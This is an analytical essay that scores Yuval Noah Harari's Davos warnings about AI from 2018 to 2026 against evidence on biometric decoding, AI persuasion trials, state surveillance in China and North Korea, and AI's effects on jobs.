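# Yuval Noah Harari's Davos warnings about AI, 2018 to 2026, and how they have held up

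## What Harari said at Davos and how it can be scored

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who has taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His books, including *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, have sold more than 50 million copies in 65 languages.

He has also presented his ideas about artificial intelligence (AI) at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum gathers heads of government, executives and academics every January. He told audiences there that whoever holds enough data about people could control them, and that machines could leave large numbers of people with no economic value. More recently he said that AI would take over law, books and religion because they all consist of words. Some of these warnings come with a date, but many do not, which limits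 what anyone can say in December 2026 about whether he was right.

### The appearances

Harari first spoke at Davos in January 2018, in the main hall between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron, according to Danaylov's *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum* (2018). The World Economic Forum's programme entry, *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018), dates the speech to 24 January and lists the journalist Gillian Tett as the other speaker. Harari's main claim was that whoever controls data controls the future, because enough data and computing power allow them to "hack" human beings, which means knowing people better than they know themselves and so being able to predict and steer them. AFP's *Data doom* (2018) highlighted a grimmer warning that elites who hack organisms might gain the power to engineer life itself.

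He sat on two panels at the same meeting. Yicai Global's *Putting Jobs Out of Work* (2018) announced the first, set for the morning of 24 January, on what employment will mean for identity and livelihood as work changes. The listed speakers included the head of McKinsey and the sociologist Arlie Hochschild. In the other, the World Economic Forum's *The Evolution of Consciousness* (2018), he, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the bioethicist Jodi Halpern discussed what AI might do to human decision-making and empathy.

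Harari's easiest Davos appearance to score is his speech of 23 January 2020, "How to Survive the 21st Century", because the Forum published the full text. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, named technological disruption as one of three existential challenges and described several forms it could take. He said automation might create a "useless class", people with no value to the economic and political system. Poorer countries might become "data colonies", formally independent but controlled by whoever holds their people's data. Regimes that monitor everyone all the time might become "digital dictatorships", a danger he summarized in an equation about biology, computing power and data. He also shared a session that year with Ren Zhengfei, founder of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

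In 2026 Harari shifted his emphasis from data to AI agents, systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In his main talk, moderated by the neuroscientist Irene Tracey on 22 January, he argued that AI will take over anything made of words. He also asked leaders whether their countries will recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and go to court as companies can (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). At Bloomberg House, on the sidelines of the meeting, he discussed human agency and AI governance with the physicist Max Tegmark.

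Two days before the main talk, Harari was much less certain on a panel with three AI researchers about new ways to build AI. Asked whether dangerous technology is safer in many hands or in few, he answered, "we just don't know" (Digital Watch, *Next Phase of Intelligence*, 2026). He wanted a self-correcting mechanism that would leave a second chance after a wrong choice. Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues (2026), in *Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's own account of the day, also report his call for humility. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his flat "will be taken over" of 22 January, which leaves it unclear how confident he really is.

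### What makes a forecast scoreable

Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next. They could not all be right, but an analyst who never says exactly what will happen, or by when, never has to admit a mistake.

A scoreable forecast therefore needs a deadline and an outcome that people on both sides of the argument could observe. If the forecaster also states a likelihood, readers can grade the confidence as well as the direction. The usual tool is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave 90% to something that did not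 happen scores 0.81. Harari says "probably", "likely", "maybe" or "will" but never gives a numerical probability, so his forecasts can be judged against what happened but cannot be given a Brier score.

Two sentences from the 2020 speech show how much the deadline matters. In one, Harari asked his audience to imagine North Korea "in twenty years", when everybody has to wear a bracelet that monitors blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity around the clock. That sets a deadline of January 2040, and a defector or a visiting diplomat could confirm the outcome. In the other, he predicted that certain companies and states would "soon" have the means to hack everyone in a systematic way. Nearly seven years later, that claim could still be confirmed, but it can hardly be proved wrong because the speech doesn't define "soon".

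Five verdicts cover the possible results:

- Came true: the outcome happened as Harari worded it, before any deadline he gave.
- Partly true: a substantial part of the outcome happened, or all of it did on a smaller scale or for fewer people than he described.
- Failed: the deadline passed without the outcome, or the evidence already contradicts the claim.
- Not yet due: the deadline lies after December 2026 and the matter is still open.
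- Too vague to score: the claim lacks a deadline or an observable outcome, and two fair-minded readers could reach opposite results.

### Conditions, disclaimers and warnings

Many of Harari's claims are conditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary questions (will the Democrats win the next election?) from conditional ones (if they win, how does that change the chances of a stock market crash?). Forecasters can score conditional forecasts too, but if the condition never holds, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong.

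This works only when people can tell whether the condition held. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* quotes Harari as saying in 2018 that digital dictatorships would rise "if we are not careful". Nobody can measure carefulness except by looking at the result, so the claim fits either outcome. Another condition from the same talk is easier to check. Harari said that if nobody regulates the ownership of data, a tiny elite may come to control the future of human societies. Anyone can look up whether legislatures have passed laws on data, but the "may" still allows for an unregulated world in which no such elite appears.

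In his 2020 speech, between the parts on technology and global cooperation, Harari said that "this is not a prophecy", that he was describing possibilities, and that technology is never deterministic. This disclaimer probably does not exempt everything he said about AI that day from scoring. It comes directly after a passage on engineered humans who lack compassion, where he used "might" and "likely". Elsewhere in the speech he used "will" with no condition attached, for instance when he said that in a couple of decades the number of people able to understand the financial system "will be exactly zero". That is a prediction, and a general disclaimer several paragraphs later does not retract it.

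A better reply for Harari is that a warning may aim to prevent what it describes. He told the same audience that anyone afraid of these possibilities could still do something about them. If governments listened and acted, and no digital dictatorship appeared as a result, it would be wrong to mark the warning as a failure, because it would have achieved its aim.

The reply is fair, but it would also excuse every warning that was mistaken. It should count only if somebody took the step Harari asked for and that step plausibly made the difference. Otherwise, a predicted outcome that did not happen counts against him. The reply also has less force for claims about what technology will be able to do, because a speech in Davos is much less likely to stop companies everywhere from building a surveillance tool than to persuade a government not to abuse one. It makes sense to split his warnings where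 possible and judge the capability separately from its use.

### The claims and their deadlines

The table lists the main AI claims from the three meetings, with deadlines counted from the date of each speech.

| Year | Claim in brief | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | We are among the last generations of *Homo sapiens* | "A century or two": 2118 to 2218 |
| 2018 | Algorithms that track eye movements, blood pressure and brain activity will know people's hidden desires | None |
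| 2018 | Digital dictatorships will rise "if we are not careful" | None |
| 2018 | Humanity will split into species if too few hands hold the data | None |
| 2020 | Automation will eliminate "millions upon millions of jobs" | "Soon" |
| 2020 | People who cannot keep retraining will form a useless class | None |
| 2020 | Some companies and governments will be able to hack everyone | "Soon" |
| 2020 | Outsiders will hold complete files on a country's politicians, judges and journalists, and may make it a data colony | "Twenty years": January 2040 |
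| 2020 | North Koreans will have to wear biometric bracelets | "Twenty years": January 2040 |
| 2020 | Algorithms might tell people where to work and whom to marry, and decide on jobs and loans | "Not-so-distant future" |
| 2020 | No human will understand the financial system | "A couple of decades": about 2040 |
| 2020 | AI and biotechnology will let humans create new life-forms | "Coming decades" |
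| 2026 | AI will take over everything made of words | None |
| 2026 | Most of the words in human minds will originate in a machine | "Soon" |
| 2026 | AIs will be able to manage a bank account, sue and run a company without humans | "Soon" |
| 2026 | It will be too late to decide whether AIs function as persons in markets, courts and churches | "10 years": January 2036 |
| 2026 | Maybe nobody at Davos will understand the financial system | "10 years": January 2036 |
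| 2026 | AI will beat Harari at putting words in order | "Two years, five years, 10 years": 2028 to 2036 |

Only seven of the eighteen claims in the table have a usable year. The earliest is 2028, for the claim about Harari's own profession, and he introduced that claim by saying he did not know how long it would take. No claim can therefore miss its date by the end of 2026, so a claim can fail only if existing evidence already contradicts it.

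In 2020 Harari said that "exactly zero" people would understand the financial system by about 2040. In 2026 he gave an earlier date, 2036, but hedged the prediction, saying that "maybe nobody in the room" would understand it.

### The last generations of Homo sapiens

Harari opened the 2018 speech by saying that we are probably one of the last generations of *Homo sapiens*. The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* (2018), published the day after the talk, quotes him as saying that "within a century or two" entities more different from us than we are from Neanderthals or chimpanzees will dominate the earth. getAbstract's summary of the video, *Will the Future Be Human?*, gives the same timeframe. At 25 years per generation, that is four to eight more generations, a longer horizon than his opening line suggests on its own.

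He had used this time horizon since at least November 2015, when he gave it in an interview, GE's *Are Humans Becoming More God-Like?* (2015). He repeated it in the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), where he called the disappearance of our species "very likely". In another 2017 talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, he gave the same horizon with less confidence: "in a century or two at most, I guess".

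Harari's claim cannot be judged yet. Because he gave a range, it fails only if people like us are still in charge in 2218.

The predicted outcome is also somewhat vague. Harari told the Carnegie Council that *Homo sapiens* would disappear because people would upgrade themselves into something else, and he ruled out the film plot in which robots kill everyone. The Davos wording is about who dominates the earth. A world in which AI systems ran everything while unaltered humans lived on would satisfy the Davos version and contradict the earlier one. And since Neanderthals were far closer to us than chimpanzees are, "more different than" either of them is an imprecise standard. None of this changes the verdict in 2026, but it would make the prediction harder to judge in 2218.

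### How other forecasters did

It is fairer to judge Harari against other forecasters than against a standard that nobody meets. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd reckons that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

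Some of the misses were large. Todd, more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, and AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median date was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

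This helps Harari up to a point. Over this period, forecasters underestimated what machines would do more often than they overestimated it, and speakers like him are usually accused of overestimating it. But Todd also notes that most people, himself included, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Harari's warnings are mostly about effects of this kind, on jobs, governments and courts. Fast progress in mathematics and programming supports the first step of his arguments, that machines will become capable enough to have these effects, but it is much weaker evidence about how societies will then use them.

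Todd could measure these errors because the forecasters had written down numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo likewise filled *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, with deliberately falsifiable predictions. Their review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was nearer 75%. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a prediction that something will happen "soon".

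## Hacking humans and digital dictatorships

Harari's warning about dictatorship depends on his claim that machines can hack individuals. Harari suggested that the equation in his 2020 speech might define life in the twenty-first century:

B × C × D = AHH

B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data and AHH is the "ability to hack humans". He listed the same three ingredients on stage with Ren Zhengfei at that meeting, according to the World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei,' hackable humans*.

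The equation is a slogan, since its terms have no units and nobody can put numbers into it. Harari presumably never meant anyone to calculate with it. Multiplying the terms does imply that each one is necessary, so a company with huge computers but no data about you could not hack you at all. Experimenters can test the idea behind the equation, that power over people comes from detailed knowledge of them.

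For the warning to come true, someone must collect data about a person, and an algorithm must work out from it what that person feels or wants. Someone must then use that knowledge to change what the person thinks or does. Finally, a government must do this to a whole population.

### Reading the body

In 2018 Harari said, as quoted by TechTalks, that algorithms will monitor "your eye movements, your blood pressure, your brain activity" as people surf the internet. He gave the example of his own homosexuality, which he had denied to himself for years. In future, he said, Amazon, Alibaba or the secret police would know such a thing before the person did.

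Brain activity is the hardest of the three to read. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang et al., 2023) describes a decoder that recovered the gist of stories people heard in a brain scanner. Each participant first spent about 16 hours in the scanner. A decoder fitted to one person worked poorly on another, and participants could defeat it by concentrating on something else.

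In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy and colleagues (2025) asked 35 volunteers to type sentences they had just memorised and reconstructed the text from the magnetic fields around their heads. They got 32% of characters wrong on average and 19% wrong for the best participants. This method needs a shielded room and a person who keeps still. Scalp electrodes are much cheaper and more portable, but the error rate with them was 67%. Both experiments are impressive, though very different from monitoring people while they shop.

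Emotion recognition from faces needs only a camera, but facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019), a review of the research, found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that spotted every scowl would still miss most anger. High accuracy scores on labelled photographs show only that the software agrees with the people who labelled them. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned most uses of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, partly because of doubts about its reliability.

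The physicist Marcelo Gleiser attacked this link a month after the 2018 speech, in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship* (Gleiser, 2018). He argued that tracking some 85 billion neurons and the trillions of connections between them is highly implausible, and that any map of a brain will leave most of it out. He accused Harari of confusing the map with the territory. The objection works against the strongest version of the claim, in which a machine knows everything about you, but much less against a weaker version, because a lender or a police force can benefit from a rough guess. Gleiser himself conceded that governments and companies may not need such fine detail to do a lot of damage.

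The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan argued in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Current Affairs*, that Harari's predictions about our biological future rely on a gene-centred view of evolution that oversimplifies how living things work. If she is right, the B in the equation is smaller than Harari assumes, and a government would learn less about its citizens from sequencing their DNA than he expects.

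### Guessing from ordinary records

Harari's example about sexuality has held up better than his claims about sensors. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), published five years before the speech, used the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers to predict personal traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly told them apart 88% of the time. That is easier than finding the gay men in a whole population, where even a small error rate among the straight majority produces many false positives. The result also shows only that the model could match what the men had already stated on their profiles, and nobody tested whether it could identify a man's sexuality before he knew it himself.

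Language models have since made this kind of guessing easier. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, list earlier studies in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from status updates, messages, Reddit posts and liked pictures. These inferences require no blood pressure readings and little biological knowledge. Harari was roughly right that algorithms would uncover private traits, but so far he has been mostly wrong about where they would get the information.

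### Changing minds

Information about a person helps control them only if it can be used to influence them. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Harari (2018) imagined hordes of bots that "press our emotional buttons better than our mother does" to sell us a car, a politician or an ideology.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence that machines can change minds. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes,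 but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. It beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

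The AI seems to have won by supplying more material than a human could type. This matters for Harari's argument because it doesn't require a machine that knows people's deepest fears. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. It is still worrying that some of the AI's material was false and that the people it was persuading were poor at telling which parts.

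The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants knew they were in a study and had agreed to a conversation about politics. Harari worries more about influence that people don't notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did too, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

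Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Real chatbots cannot make users listen to a political argument, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their trial covered only one policy, and a chatbot that raised the subject itself might persuade more, though users might notice.

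Political campaigns face the same difficulty. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a campaign must first get voters to talk to the model, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls getting their attention the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving is useful to a campaign, but it is far from evidence of mind control. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for large effects outside experiments and found no evidence of them. A successful covert campaign would be hard to spot,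 so this lack of evidence tells us less than the eight-week trial does.

### How much personal data adds

The equation implies not only that AI can persuade people, but also that data about the target matters a great deal. Several trials have varied that data.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. For some, the model had personal information, such as their starting opinion, their explanation of it, and their age, gender, ideology and party. Without this information, a conversation moved opinion by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of that effect, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

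Computing power had a larger effect, though far smaller than the equation implies. In the equation, ten times as much computing power (C) gives ten times the result. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the leading ones would gain 1.59 points on a base of 10.6, an improvement of 15%. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a larger gain.

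For a while, a smaller trial seemed to show the opposite. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate for about ten minutes against a human or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, its lead over humans was not statistically significant. The original paper also reported that personalised GPT-4 beat ordinary GPT-4, with a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

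That last result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected p-value as 0.07. The estimated advantage from personal data is still large, at 49% higher odds, but plausible values range from −3% to +128%. The trial was too small to determine whether personal data helped.

Other results are mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found across 1,788 participants that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones. Argyle and co-authors (2025) found no evidence that targeted political messages do much better than a single generic one. The *Science* trials deserve the most weight because they are by far the largest and estimate the effect most precisely.

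A defender of Harari could reasonably reply that a model without a file on you still learns about you from what you type, so the comparison was never between having personal data and having none. The defender could also say that age and party reveal little compared with the medical histories, sexual secrets and corrupt dealings Harari talked about in 2020. The second reply is partly right, but secrets like these are material for blackmail, an old method that doesn't require any understanding of the victim's brain. The trials so far suggest that personal data plays a minor part in persuasion, which is what the equation was supposed to explain.

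### Would central control of data beat democracy?

Harari's argument about governments starts from the Cold War. His *Atlantic* essay describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, no central office could process all the information fast enough, which Harari says is one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

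AI might reverse this, because machine learning improves with more data. Harari argues that a database holding everything about a billion people would produce much better algorithms than one that holds only partial information on a million people to protect privacy. He thinks a regime that forced all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records would gain an immense advantage in medical research.

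The first step is sound, but the size of the advantage is doubtful. When a researcher estimates an average from a random sample, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so sampling a thousand times more people makes the estimate only about 32 times more precise. For many questions, a million people are plenty. More data also doesn't correct systematic errors in the records, and people who fear the government have good reasons to falsify theirs. Democracies can build large databases too. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers.

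A fair test would pick a task that both kinds of government attempt, such as predicting disease or managing an economic shock, and compare results over a fixed period. It would also have to separate the effect of centralised data from differences in wealth and education. Harari proposed no such test and said only that AI "might" tip the balance. Evidence that surveillance helps a regime stay in power doesn't settle the question, because a government that is very good at stopping protests can still run the country badly.

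### Surveillance in China

China's pandemic health codes came close to what Harari feared. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could keep someone off trains and out of public buildings.

In June 2022, depositors at several rural banks in Henan province planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest because the banks had frozen their savings. Many found that their Covid health codes had turned red although they were not infected. City investigators later said officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the authorities punished five officials.

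The case supports part of Harari's warning. A few local officials could restrict the movements of more than a thousand people without sending any police. But the officials only needed to know who the depositors were, not what they felt. The episode also shows the weakness of centralised data, because a red code that might mean "infected" or "angry with a bank" is less useful for controlling an epidemic. The red codes didn't stop the protests, either. Depositors gathered in Zhengzhou again in July, and in November people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the pandemic controls, most of which the government dropped in December.

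In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched records of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial-recognition software. Local authorities bought more of the software after unrest. Places that had bought more then saw fewer protests under conditions, such as good weather, that usually bring people onto the streets. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new software, including for commercial customers. This is the best evidence for Harari's political claim, because it suggests that AI helps an authoritarian government stay in control and that the government's demand helps the AI industry. However, the study concerns cameras in public places, which identify faces but do not reveal private feelings.

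In *The Atlantic*, Harari had already given an example of control without understanding. He wrote that in 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning!" on Facebook beside a picture of a bulldozer. Facebook's software mistranslated the words as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested the man before they realised the mistake.

The worldwide trend fits Harari's warning but doesn't confirm his explanation. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies were in the majority (*Democracy Report 2025*). Much of the decline in democracy comes from elected leaders weakening courts and the press, which they can do without AI.

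### North Korean bracelets

Harari imagined that by 2040 North Korea would use bracelets to expose disloyal feelings. Someone who clapped for the leader while feeling angry would be in a labour camp the next day.

No public evidence shows that North Korea has anything like this. Outsiders have documented more ordinary tools, which record what people look at and say. The BBC reported in 2025 that a smartphone smuggled out of the country took a screenshot every five minutes and saved it in a folder the owner could not open. The UN human rights office said the same year that surveillance there had become more pervasive over the past decade, with help from new technology.

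A sensor on the wrist is also poorly placed to measure brain activity, and a raised pulse may come from anger, excitement or climbing stairs. If the bracelet wrongly flagged only 5% of loyal listeners, one speech would produce up to 1.3 million false accusations in a country of about 26 million people. A regime that rules by fear might accept some of these errors, since a bracelet that people believe in could frighten them into obedience even if it didn't work. It is therefore more plausible that a regime would use such bracelets than that the bracelets could read people's minds.

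### Verdicts

| Link in the chain | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms read eye movements, blood pressure and brain activity as people browse | Too vague to score | It has not happened, and Harari gave no deadline |
| Algorithms uncover private traits such as sexuality | Partly true | They can often guess from online records; nobody has shown that they know first |
| AI can manipulate people's decisions | Partly true | It out-persuades experts in open conversation, but the effect fades and eight weeks of stealth did little |
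| Personal data is what gives AI this power | Failed | Personalisation added about a twentieth in the largest trials; richer data could still change this |
| Centralised data processing will beat distributed processing | Too vague to score | Harari said "might" and named no date or measure |
| Regimes use data to monitor and control everyone | Partly true | China has used it against protesters, but no government watches everyone all the time |
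| North Koreans must wear biometric bracelets | Not yet due | The deadline is January 2040 |

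## The useless class and data colonies

In his 2020 speech, Harari also warned that automation would split societies into a powerful elite and a "useless class", and that AI would split the world into a few rich technology hubs and many poor data colonies.

### How people would become useless

Harari's "useless class" is made up of people who cannot keep retraining for new jobs. In his account, automation removes jobs and the economy creates new ones that need different skills, so people who lose their jobs must retrain. Because AI keeps improving, the new jobs disappear in turn and people must retrain again. Harari added that members of this class would not be useless to their friends and families.

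On the 2018 panel about work, Harari said that people will have to reinvent themselves every ten years, and that this will be especially hard for those in their 40s or 50s, according to *Government intervention is required to help transition to new jobs*, a report on the Israeli science website Hayadan.

In an essay for *Nature*, Harari wrote that creating jobs might be easier than retraining people to fill them. A country could therefore have both plenty of vacancies and a useless class, so a fair test of his warning has to count people who have given up looking for work.

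The essay also suggests that people who lose their economic value lose their political weight. Pensioners fit this argument poorly. Most no longer work, yet elected governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. The argument is more convincing for dictatorships, where a ruler who doesn't need workers has less reason to keep them healthy and educated.

### The truck driver and the software engineer

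Harari asked his 2020 audience to imagine a fifty-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle. Harari questioned how the driver could move into one of the new jobs, such as designing software or teaching yoga to engineers.

At the time, software seemed an obvious field for displaced workers to move into. According to Hayadan, one speaker on the 2018 panel described a West Virginia programme that taught coal miners to program and had signed up 700 people. The head of the IT company HCL estimated that the technology sector had more than a million jobs it could not fill for lack of skilled workers.

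Self-driving vehicles have had little effect on driving jobs. The US government's annual survey of employers counted about 1.8 million drivers of heavy trucks in May 2020 and about 2.07 million in May 2024. A broader count by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which includes drivers who also sell what they deliver, was 3.58 million in 2025. The trucking industry had 0.17% more jobs in June 2025 than a year earlier, according to FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs* (2025). Employment was still flat in spring 2026, and the industry source quoted in FreightWaves' *Up, then down* blamed fuel prices, regulation and years of weak freight rates.

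The American company Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, using a handful of trucks. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software still did the driving. Aurora said that year that it aimed to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Even 500 would amount to one for every 4,000 or so heavy-truck drivers in the country. Each can do the work of two or three drivers because it can run day and night, but 500 would still do only a tiny share of those drivers' work.

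AI reached software much sooner. The same employer survey counted about 1.36 million software developers in May 2021 and 1.65 million in May 2024, with almost no growth in the final year. The trend differs by age. *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022* (Batycka, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as showing that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of those aged 30 and over has grown 6% to 12%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks payroll records, shows the same pattern.

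The older developers who are doing well have years of experience, and a man of fifty entering the field would have none. He would be competing for beginners' jobs, which have become scarcer. Teaching yoga may be the better choice. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has no figures for yoga teachers, but it tracks home health aides, whose work is also physical and personal. Among those aides, employment has grown fastest for the youngest workers.

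Harari's example therefore gets the order of events wrong. In his defence, he said in the same passage that the new jobs would themselves change and vanish, and software development may be an early case of this. But it is too soon to write the profession off. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, notes that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing slowly and that job advertisements for developers have recently grown faster than those for other occupations.

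### Two studies that seem to disagree

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect, then followed employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

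Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people in the exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had grown as fast as their peers' (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by 6%. Firms made most of the reduction by hiring fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them.

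Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Without controls, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves that to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8, which is no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

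In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) observed who actually used AI, which the American study could not do. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%.

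Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But it fell no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, which is hard to explain if chatbots were replacing young staff.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents, and much of the American gap opened later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out a weakness in comparing firms, because a firm may stop hiring juniors when it expects AI to do their work soon, even if it has not adopted any. The most reasonable reading is that AI probably explains some of the recent fall in entry-level hiring, other causes explain much of the earlier fall, and experienced workers have so far lost little.

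The Danish study also found that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, and that those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers. Ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs, so AI may not be the cause. Still, Harari treats AI only as the reason people must retrain, when it could also help them retrain.

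Retraining looks harder for those who have already lost a job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, that finding a job takes about five weeks longer, and that the new job is also exposed to AI. This fits Harari's picture of people who have to adapt repeatedly, though a five-week delay is far from permanent uselessness.

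### Unemployment and layoffs

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That is low by historical standards, but the figure leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the useless class would consist largely of them. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by a million over the year, though retirement and lower immigration can also shrink it.

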